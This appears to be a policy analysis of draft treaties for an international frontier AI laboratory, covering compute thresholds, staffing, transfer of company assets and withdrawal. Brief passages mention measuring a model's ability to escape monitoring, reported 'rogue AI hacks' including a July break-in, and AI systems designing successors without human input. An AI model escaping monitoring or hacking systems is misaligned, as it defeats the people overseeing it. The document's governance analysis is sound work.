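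Critics doubt that a coalition of democracies would be enough. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a biological weapon designed with AI could threaten people inside and outside the coalition. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

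Employees of Chinese developers contributed to the Singapore Consensus only as individuals. American employees have also acted separately from their employers. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international co-ordination. Some of them might report problems to a treaty board if the contract protected them from dismissal.

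### Whether company involvement helps or harms

Belfield argues that a laboratory is more feasible if companies take part willingly. Buying the leading companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. The Defense Production Act, the main American law he thinks the government might use, mostly requires companies to fill government orders before others and is less suited to directing their research. Technology companies also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so stopping them from profiting from AI could cause a stock market crash.

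Companies would bring money as well as staff. Belfield points out that they already plan to invest tens of billions of dollars. A public-private partnership could use that money, whereas a state monopoly might lose it. In Forethought's plan, access to much larger training runs would help persuade companies to work for the project.

Many of the drafts exist because their writers do not trust companies to restrain themselves. Belfield lists competition, shareholders and limited cash as pressures to release AI too quickly. A monopoly contract would remove most of the competition, but the contractor would still have shareholders, and its executives would often own shares. He also concedes that his partnership could reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one, which would leave less room for different technical approaches.

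His case for involving companies is strong where it rests on money and expertise, but it does not require giving them control over safety tests or releases. A treaty could pay a contractor generously and leave both to other bodies. Companies would probably accept less control if the alternative were a ban on frontier work, but few governments have shown any sign of threatening one.

Belfield suggests that institutions such as Congress and the courts oversee the partnership to prevent misuse of its power. The institutions he names are American, and the contractor probably would be too. If Japan or the Netherlands helped pay for the project, its parliament would need its own right to question the company and see the evaluators' reports.

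## Compute and staff: the drafts' figures against the AI of 2026

The drafts give few figures, and most of those are compute thresholds written between 2023 and early 2026. These thresholds have become outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute.

### What 10^24 FLOP buys

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold every year. The paper uses scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. To measure the effect of compute alone, it looks at three families of Llama models, which Meta had trained at different sizes with the same methods. On average, a model gained 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Leading models gained a further 0.297 points a year that extra compute didn't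 explain, which the paper attributes to better algorithms. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, which is the yearly reduction in compute.

Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 216. A run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 therefore achieves what took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2023, ten times GPT-4's training compute. A company that obeyed MAGIC's suggested cap could now train a model well beyond GPT-4, which the cap would have outlawed.

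The sixfold rate is uncertain. The three Llama families gave yearly rates of about four, five and twenty, and the full range runs from one (no progress) to fifty. At fourfold a year, 10^24 FLOP would now be equivalent to 6.4 × 10^25, and at twentyfold to 8 × 10^27. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the highest rate. They also assume that small and large runs benefit equally, which they lacked the data to test.

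The table applies the sixfold rate to four limits. The last column assumes chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

| Limit | Approximate age | Same capability in late 2026 | Time on 100 chips at full speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAGIC, cap on everyone else: 10^24 FLOP | 3 years | 4.6 × 10^21 | 13 hours |
| TAISC, ceiling for its laboratory: 2.5 × 10^25 | 3 years | 1.2 × 10^23 | 13 days |
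| Scher and colleagues, general ban: 10^24 | 1 year | 1.7 × 10^23 | 19 days |
| Intelsat for AGI, approval needed: 10^27 | 1 year | 1.7 × 10^26 | 53 years |

If MAGIC had lowered its cap at this rate, its inspectors would now be looking for 100 chips that ran overnight, with almost no chance of finding them.

### Frontier models below 10^26

The highest limit has a different problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes training after a model's first stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026).

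Under the Intelsat for AGI text, a member could have trained any of those models without approval or oversight. Most of Belfield's national regulation, which starts at roughly 10^26, would not have covered them either. TAISC's ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25, by contrast, might stop even the joint laboratory from matching a company's current model.

A model's compute is also a poor guide to how capable it is relative to other models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Many Claude models released in 2026 are more capable than Grok-3 and used less compute.

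Kaplan's word "most" allows for some larger runs. In the same LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's largest models used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the next will use about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, Forethought's limit would first affect Anthropic in 2027, and then only its largest model.

backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. That seems right for now. A run of 10^26 FLOP still occupies 10,000 chips for about four months, and inspectors can find a site of that size. But at the sixfold rate, about 1,700 chips could match it in the same time a year later, and fewer than 300 a year after that.

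### Machines and money

The companies' total computing is far larger than these training runs suggest, because they also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year.

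The European blueprint is the best plan to test against these numbers because it specifies its machines. Its 200,000 GB200 units contain 400,000 chips. If each chip matches about 2.5 of Nvidia's H100s, the laboratory would have the equivalent of a million H100s. Running at a third of full speed, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in three and a half days. The blueprint therefore provides enough compute for a training run at the 2026 frontier.

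The blueprint looks much smaller beside everything else a frontier company does. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing at around 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent, or two to three million. Those figures are a year old. The blueprint would draw about 470 megawatts over as many as five campuses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, had 946 megawatts for its computers alone. Anthropic's commitments are more than twenty times the blueprint's €31.5 billion, although they may cover a longer period and pay partly for serving customers.

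A public laboratory with the blueprint's budget could therefore afford a frontier-sized training run, but far fewer of the experiments researchers use to decide what to run. The same applies to the new European Future AI Initiative. If it spent half of its first €1 billion on renting H100s at €2 an hour (a price assumed for illustration), it could buy about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with the chips running at a third of full speed. That is enough for three runs of the size Kaplan describes, but the initiative would still lack the secret methods that let Anthropic get so much from each run.

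The two American-led plans assume much larger runs. Belfield's 2030 projection of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 2,000 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under, and his 5-gigawatt site would need about five times the power of Colossus 2. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. For comparison, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison 2025). A run at Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.7 billion, at $2 per chip-hour and with the chips running at a third of full speed.

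These projections may still prove right for the very largest runs, since companies can use better algorithms and more chips together. But a government shouldn't commit hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that one enormous run puts a laboratory ahead. It would do better to ask for a budget that separates training, experiments, safety research and use of the finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public see how a company allocates its compute, and a treaty could require the same of the laboratory. The budget would also need regular increases. If rivals' spending kept growing fourfold a year, a fixed budget would shrink to one-sixteenth of its original size relative to theirs in two years.

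### Staff in a laboratory where AI does much of the work

The blueprint also has the clearest headcount, with 3,000 people at an average cost of €500,000 a year each. Scher and colleagues give a range for the number of people with the skills to advance frontier AI, and 10,000 is within it. If that were the number, and half of the laboratory's staff had to have those skills, the laboratory would need to recruit about one in seven of them.

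Strict vetting would make recruiting harder. Hausenloy and colleagues want to monitor the private lives of MAGIC's staff, and cite nuclear facilities that monitor finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Belfield's partnership would work under American security rules, which often require citizenship. Under the European blueprint, a researcher's access to the most sensitive work could depend on how much their government had paid. MAGIC is the only one of the three meant to recruit worldwide, but such vetting might still leave it with staff from only a handful of allied countries.

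Rules on later employment could put people off joining as much as the vetting. Hausenloy and colleagues would ban staff who leave MAGIC from similar AI work, and they give no end date for the ban. Even without the ban, MAGIC's monopoly would make it illegal for its former scientists to do frontier research anywhere in the member states. A fairer clause would set a limit, such as the three years that applied to members of the High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community, and pay former staff who could not find other suitable work.

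AI has changed how many researchers such a laboratory needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now succeed half of the time on some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research.

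A joint laboratory could therefore replace some of its staff with chips. At €2 per chip-hour, one €500,000 post costs as much as running 28 chips all year, and a director under pressure to keep up would often choose the chips. A laboratory under GUARD's ban on AI improving AI could not replace its researchers this way, and would probably need many more of them.

Fewer researchers would mean fewer people to vet and fewer who could leak. But a laboratory that relies on AI agents needs enough people to check what the agents do, and those checkers are easy to cut because their work produces no new model. A treaty could protect their jobs by setting a minimum share of spending on human reviewers, evaluators and security staff, instead of fixing a total headcount.

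If 50 people directed thousands of agents, a member state with 100 citizens working elsewhere in the laboratory would have little influence on the research, so it should ask for places among the 50. MAGIC's plan to divide up the work so that few people saw all of it would also need to change. An agent that can search the whole code base could see every part of the work, so the access rules would have to cover agents as well as people.

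### Who may move a threshold

Several drafters expected their figures to become outdated and let an organisation change them. The CIGI outline gives the decision to a political council. Forethought leaves it "up to Intelsat for AGI", where the United States would apparently have enough votes to decide alone.

Scher and colleagues give the most detailed procedure for changing thresholds. A technical body would propose changes through its Director-General, whom the United States and China would jointly appoint to a four-year term. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of the Executive Council, where each member has a veto.

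This is fast enough for an emergency, but it favours the looser limit. Suppose the Director-General learned of a breakthrough on 1 March and cut the limit from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If either Washington or Beijing refused to approve the cut, the old limit would return at the end of the month, and a company could then start a run that the cut had blocked. The agreement doesn't specify whether the Director-General could issue the same order again.

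Thirty days is also short compared with the time needed to gather evidence. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability scale could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations with moderate noise, the scale took two to three months to detect a doubling of the pace. It also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration. They recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, which would be a sensible use in a treaty. An emergency cut that lasted six months would give the investigators time to finish.

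OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would agree not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over FLOP because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips.

But a limit on loss misses the second stage of training, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of three Claude Sonnet models that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push developers towards more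 reinforcement learning, which has safety risks of its own. Scher and colleagues would partly address this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model, the model's ability to escape monitoring, and the share of work on new systems that AI does. This combination would be harder to manipulate than a single number, but also harder to write into law. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

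Whatever measure the threshold uses, the body that sets it needs access to the companies' internal information. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A treaty council could hardly work that way, because a government asked to halt a training run worth billions would want proof, and the proof might be the method the treaty was meant to contain. One compromise would be a small panel with one cleared expert from each government that holds a veto. The panel would see all the evidence and report only whether it justified the change.

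California is considering limits that would not depend on a FLOP figure. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's July break-in. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations, including a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors without human input. Forethought's treaty text already includes a test of whether a model can automate AI research. Its drafters could apply that test to every member's models, regardless of training compute, and keep the FLOP threshold as a guide to where inspectors should look first.

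## Starting the laboratory, taking over existing labs, and leaving

A compute threshold binds no one until the treaty containing it takes effect, and the laboratory may not open for years after that. Drafters have to decide whether the limits or the laboratory should come first, what happens to existing companies' models and machines, and what a member may keep when it leaves.

### Ban first, laboratory first, or both together

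Miotti's 2023 treaty and the agreement by Scher and colleagues begin with a ban. Article I of the Scher agreement forbids each member to develop superintelligence and requires it to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop non-members from doing so. A joint project might follow years later. GUARD would also come after a ban, in the second phase of *A Narrow Path*. Starting with a ban is the quickest way to set limits, because governments can forbid training without agreeing on a site, a budget or a director. But they would give up frontier AI before receiving anything in return, and the companies' researchers might find other work before the laboratory could hire them.

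MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would start the laboratory and the restrictions on outside development together. Hausenloy and colleagues want an immediate restriction on all advanced AI development outside the laboratory, and Forethought puts its 10^27 FLOP limit in the same treaty as the laboratory. A ban can take effect in a day, but a laboratory needs buildings, staff and chips. Until MAGIC had these, nobody could legally do frontier research, including the safety research that is MAGIC's main purpose. Drafters could delay the ban until the laboratory was ready, but companies would then have longer to prepare for it.

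The European blueprint and Belfield's allied partnership would start the laboratory first. The blueprint has no ban, and Belfield would bring in the remaining company projects only in his fourth phase, after a pilot. Governments could see whether the institution worked before giving it a near-monopoly, but the companies would keep growing in the meantime and become more expensive to absorb.

Forethought also suggests that a small group of other democracies first form a coalition, then make an agreement with the United States, and only then invite more countries. Forming a coalition first would give these democracies more bargaining power than if each negotiated with the United States alone.

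### How long CERN, ITER and Intelsat took

The histories of ITER, CERN and Intelsat show how much time can pass between signature, entry into force and first operation. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France.

| Organisation | First agreement | Permanent treaty opened or signed | Permanent treaty in force | First operation |
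|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 15 February 1952 (interim) | 1 July 1953 | 29 September 1954 | 1957 (first accelerator) |
| Intelsat | 20 August 1964 (interim) | 20 August 1971 | 12 February 1973 | 1965 (first satellite) |
| ITER | 21 November 2006 | 21 November 2006 | 24 October 2007 | Fusion planned for 2035 |

CERN's founding treaty could not take effect until France or West Germany, two of its largest contributors, had ratified it. Together they were due to pay 41.54 per cent of the costs, and the treaty required the ratifying states to account for 75 per cent. Both ratified on the day it took effect, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation for Nuclear Research*, a Dutch government treaty record.

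ITER's treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), took effect after 11 months, faster than CERN's, but the reactor is far behind schedule. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that construction began in 2010 and that the target for first operation slipped from 2018 to 2025. Fusion experiments with deuterium are now planned for 2035. Members supply components as part of their contributions, so delays in one country can hold up the others. Europe was due to make seven of the nine steel sections of the reactor vessel. South Korea took over two of them in 2016 and delivered its last section in 2024, while Europe delivered its last in 2026.

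Intelsat began operating fastest. SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* dates the organisation to August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit the next year, partly because an existing company, COMSAT, managed the work. An AI laboratory could also start quickly if it hired an existing developer. If it built its own data centres from components supplied by each member, it might repeat ITER's delays.

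Even CERN's 15 months between signature and entry into force would be a long time in AI. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time, were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about 18-fold in 15 months (15 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.2 doublings). If models could do 27-hour tasks when governments signed the treaty, they could do tasks of about 490 hours, or 12 working weeks, when it took effect. The trend may not hold for that long, but drafters should not assume that AI will have the same capabilities when the treaty takes effect as it did during negotiations.

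Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall to about a ninth over the same 15 months, so a threshold could be badly outdated before it had restricted anyone.

### Starting work before the treaty takes effect

CERN's founders used their interim agreement to start work at once. CERN's *Early beginnings* describes how the provisional council met in May 1952 and appointed its first five officials. One of them, Cornelis Bakker, led the group planning the first accelerator. The council chose Geneva that October. According to *The 600 MeV Synchrocyclotron (SC)*, workers broke ground there in May 1954, four months before the permanent treaty took effect. The permanent council then put Bakker in charge of building that accelerator.

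Intelsat's interim treaty did more, because the organisation ran satellites under it for years. The treaty let Intelsat start sooner but left the permanent rules unsettled. *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967) records that the governing committee had to submit its recommendations by 1 January 1969. Governments opened the permanent treaty for signature more than two and a half years after that date, and it came into force 18 months later.

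ITER's members used provisional application, in which states follow a treaty they have signed but not yet ratified. An arrangement printed with the treaty in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006) took effect on signature. It committed the signatories to follow the treaty as fully as their domestic laws allowed, and any of them could leave the arrangement on 120 days' notice. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006), the provisional organisation could hire staff, sign contracts, own property and obtain licences within the EU. The permanent organisation would inherit all its rights and obligations, so suppliers' contracts would not lapse.

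An AI laboratory could use the same period to vet staff, choose sites and order chips. It should not receive frontier model weights during this time, because the rules on security and release would not yet firmly bind the members.

Governments can also save time by drafting a treaty before they need it. Chatham House calls such texts "off-the-shelf" and gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of greenhouse gases used in cooling. A US-led draft was ready years before governments adopted the amendment. Chatham House recommends that an AI text fix the main obligations in advance, consist of parts that governments can adapt to a particular crisis, and rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Forethought wrote its outline for a similar reason, so that it would be available if political opinion suddenly changed.

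Chatham House would leave difficult questions about enforcement and sharing costs until governments were ready to bring the treaty into force. That may work for a treaty on reporting incidents, but a joint laboratory needs money and a voting rule on its first day, and a crisis would be a bad time to negotiate them. Drafters should at least prepare two or three complete versions so that leaders could choose quickly.

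### Taking over a company's work

Several drafts have provisions that affect what an absorbed company owns or does, but these fall well short of a full transfer clause.

| What the laboratory might take over | Nearest provision |
|---|---|
| Training runs in progress | Intelsat for AGI: approval and oversight above 10^27 FLOP |
| Model weights | Miotti's treaty: ban on possessing or using systems above the cap |
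| Staff | MAGIC: recruitment through exclusive access to computing power |
| Chips and cloud contracts | IOCCR: gradual merger of large computing sites; allied partnership: first claim on new chips |
| Investors' claims | Intelsat for AGI: companies may buy non-voting shares |

Some large training runs will probably be under way when the treaty takes effect. Forethought proposes no separate rule for them. Suppose a company has used 8 × 10^26 FLOP by then and plans to reach 1.8 × 10^27. If only later training counts, it can add 10^27 FLOP and finish a model well above the limit without approval. The clause should therefore count all compute used since the run began. It could require the company to stop at the limit and deposit its latest checkpoint with the laboratory, which would decide whether to continue the run.

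The ITER agreement distinguishes between technology a company already owned and technology developed for the project, which is a useful distinction for finished models. The company keeps its existing technology but must license whatever ITER needs. If that includes trade secrets, ITER may use them only for limited purposes, such as operating and repairing the reactor, and must pay for any damage caused by misuse.

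An AI laboratory could similarly obtain the right to run and study a company's model, while the company kept ownership. This would suit a laboratory that competes with companies. If the laboratory had a monopoly, the company might have to delete its own copies, so the laboratory should buy the model outright. Inspectors could watch the company erase its servers, but they could not prove that no copy remained elsewhere.

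Staff are harder to transfer because they can refuse. ITER employs some people directly and borrows others from its members, for terms of up to five years. A laboratory could borrow company teams to get started, but employees who expected to return to a competitor would have divided loyalties. It would be better to make the most sensitive posts permanent. The treaty could require members to override any employment terms that stopped people from accepting those posts.

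An existing lab's chips come with debts and contracts. A laboratory that absorbed Anthropic, for example, would have to take on, renegotiate or pay to cancel roughly $895 billion of spending commitments. Under ITER's rules, members are not liable for the organisation's debts. If the new laboratory had the same rule, cloud companies would be unlikely to accept it as a customer unless governments guaranteed the payments, which at ITER would require a unanimous vote.

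Investors would also expect payment. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and many investment treaties give foreign shareholders similar protection. Forcing labs to hand over chips or weights would be much more likely to count as a taking than limiting new training. Governments therefore have a financial reason to ban new training rather than absorb existing labs, even if absorbing them would give the joint laboratory a better start.

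The valuation date could greatly change how much members pay for a company. Suppose a company is worth $800 billion before treaty talks begin and $300 billion once investors expect a ban. Paying the later price would leave investors with a $500 billion loss. Paying the earlier price would compensate them for profits the company could no longer legally earn. The treaty should specify the date and require separate payment for assets the laboratory receives.

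Governments could also pay investors partly in shares of the laboratory. Under Forethought's text, the owners of an absorbed company could receive some of the 23 per cent of equity meant for later buyers. Drafters would first have to correct the voting rule that favours the United States when companies hold those shares.

### The race before the start date

A company that expects a ban has good reasons to finish its largest training runs before the ban starts. It might keep selling the resulting models, or get a better price for them from the laboratory. It might also publish its weights, which no later treaty could reverse.

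Developers could complete several large training runs between a treaty's signature and its entry into force. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, needs about 116 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. It could complete almost four such runs in the 15 months that CERN's convention took to enter into force. Finke describes the same problem at the end of a treaty, when developers who expect a ban to expire may spend its last months preparing to expand.

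A standstill clause could address this by applying the training limit from the day of signature. It should also set an earlier cut-off date, such as the day governments announce the talks. Once the treaty took effect, any model that had passed the limit after that date would be illegal to keep or use outside the laboratory, and its developer would receive no compensation. Owners would receive no more than the purchase price for chips ordered after the cut-off. This would remove most of the financial reward for racing, although a company might still race in the hope that the treaty would fail.

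General treaty law gives some support, because Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a state that has signed a treaty not to defeat its object and purpose before it takes effect. But that duty is vague and binds governments, not companies. Provisional application has a similar weakness if it copies ITER's exception for domestic law. A government with no legal power to stop a training run could sign the treaty and still let the run continue. The main AI powers would therefore need to pass national laws before signing, or at least before they announced a date for the ban. Those laws would also have to address compensation for forfeited models, which courts might otherwise treat as taken property.

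Forethought's test of good standing could also discourage governments from racing. Read literally, it disqualifies a non-member even for training runs that exceeded the limit before the organisation existed, when nobody could have given permission. If drafters intend this, they should publish the rule as early as possible, because it can only deter governments that know about it.

### Leaving the treaty and closing the laboratory

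Under Article 26 of the ITER agreement, members can give notice of withdrawal only after ten years, and the host, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), cannot withdraw. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost, and if the reactor is already operating, the member must also help pay to dismantle it. The member keeps its licences to use ITER's technology.

The financial terms would suit an AI laboratory, but licences that continue after a state withdraws would not. A state that kept a copy of a frontier model could leave the treaty and train the model further without any limit. The treaty should end a member's access as soon as the member gives notice of withdrawal, but keep its financial obligations in force.

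Unlike CERN's convention, the ITER agreement has no article on expelling a member. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in the project despite EU sanctions. Keeping such a member may be tolerable in research that members are supposed to share. An AI laboratory would need a way to suspend a hostile member's access within hours, even if formal expulsion took longer.

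The United Kingdom lost its automatic place in ITER without withdrawing under Article 26. It had taken part through Euratom, which it left when it left the EU in 2020. Euratom remained the host, so the rule that the host cannot withdraw did not prevent this. An AI treaty that admitted the EU as one member could have the same gap. A country might leave the EU with one of the laboratory's data centres on its territory, so every state that hosts machines should also sign in its own name.

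Leaving the laboratory should be separate from leaving the limits on training. A government that no longer wants to pay for joint research could give up its votes and access but remain bound by the limits. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from the limits, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a survey he cites. He chose a short period because a state outside the treaty might catch up quickly. If no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would include no withdrawal clause.

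Forethought's text has no withdrawal clause, which leaves open whether members could legally leave. Under the Vienna Convention, members generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. A determined government may leave anyway. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and several governments still do not recognise that withdrawal.

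The safest arrangement is for no member to receive a complete copy of the weights. Forethought's plan to divide the decryption key among nine founders, with any six able to recover it, would help but would need a rule for departures. If four founders left with their parts of the key, neither they nor the remaining five could decrypt the stored model. The members should therefore create a new key during the notice period and divide it among those who are staying. They would also have to remove any working copies from data centres in the departing states, though those states' governments could prevent this.

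If the laboratory closed and its members divided its assets, as CERN's members would divide surplus money, each might receive a copy of its most dangerous models. The treaty should require the members to vote on whether to delete each model or place it under another international body's control. That decision should need at least the majority required to release the model's weights.

ITER's closure arrangements are more detailed. The organisation must build up a fund for dismantling the reactor, then hand both to France, which remains bound to use the technology peacefully. An AI laboratory could set aside money to guard its weights after closure. But its host would be much more tempted to keep what it received, because a frontier model is valuable, whereas a used fusion reactor is mostly a burden.

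A fixed closing date can also come too early. ITER's treaty runs for 35 years from 2007, with the last five normally reserved for shutting the reactor down. If fusion experiments begin in 2035 as planned, they would have about two years before the shutdown period. The members can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but they have to agree unanimously by October 2036.

According to ITSO, a 2001 restructuring of Intelsat created a private company, Intelsat S.A., and left ITSO as a public intergovernmental organisation. If an AI laboratory's members did the same, the company could acquire models that governments had paid for and that private developers had been forbidden to build. Forethought would require two-thirds of the votes to transfer intellectual property to a company. The same rule should cover a sale of the laboratory itself, because members could otherwise avoid the vote by selling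 the laboratory with its models.
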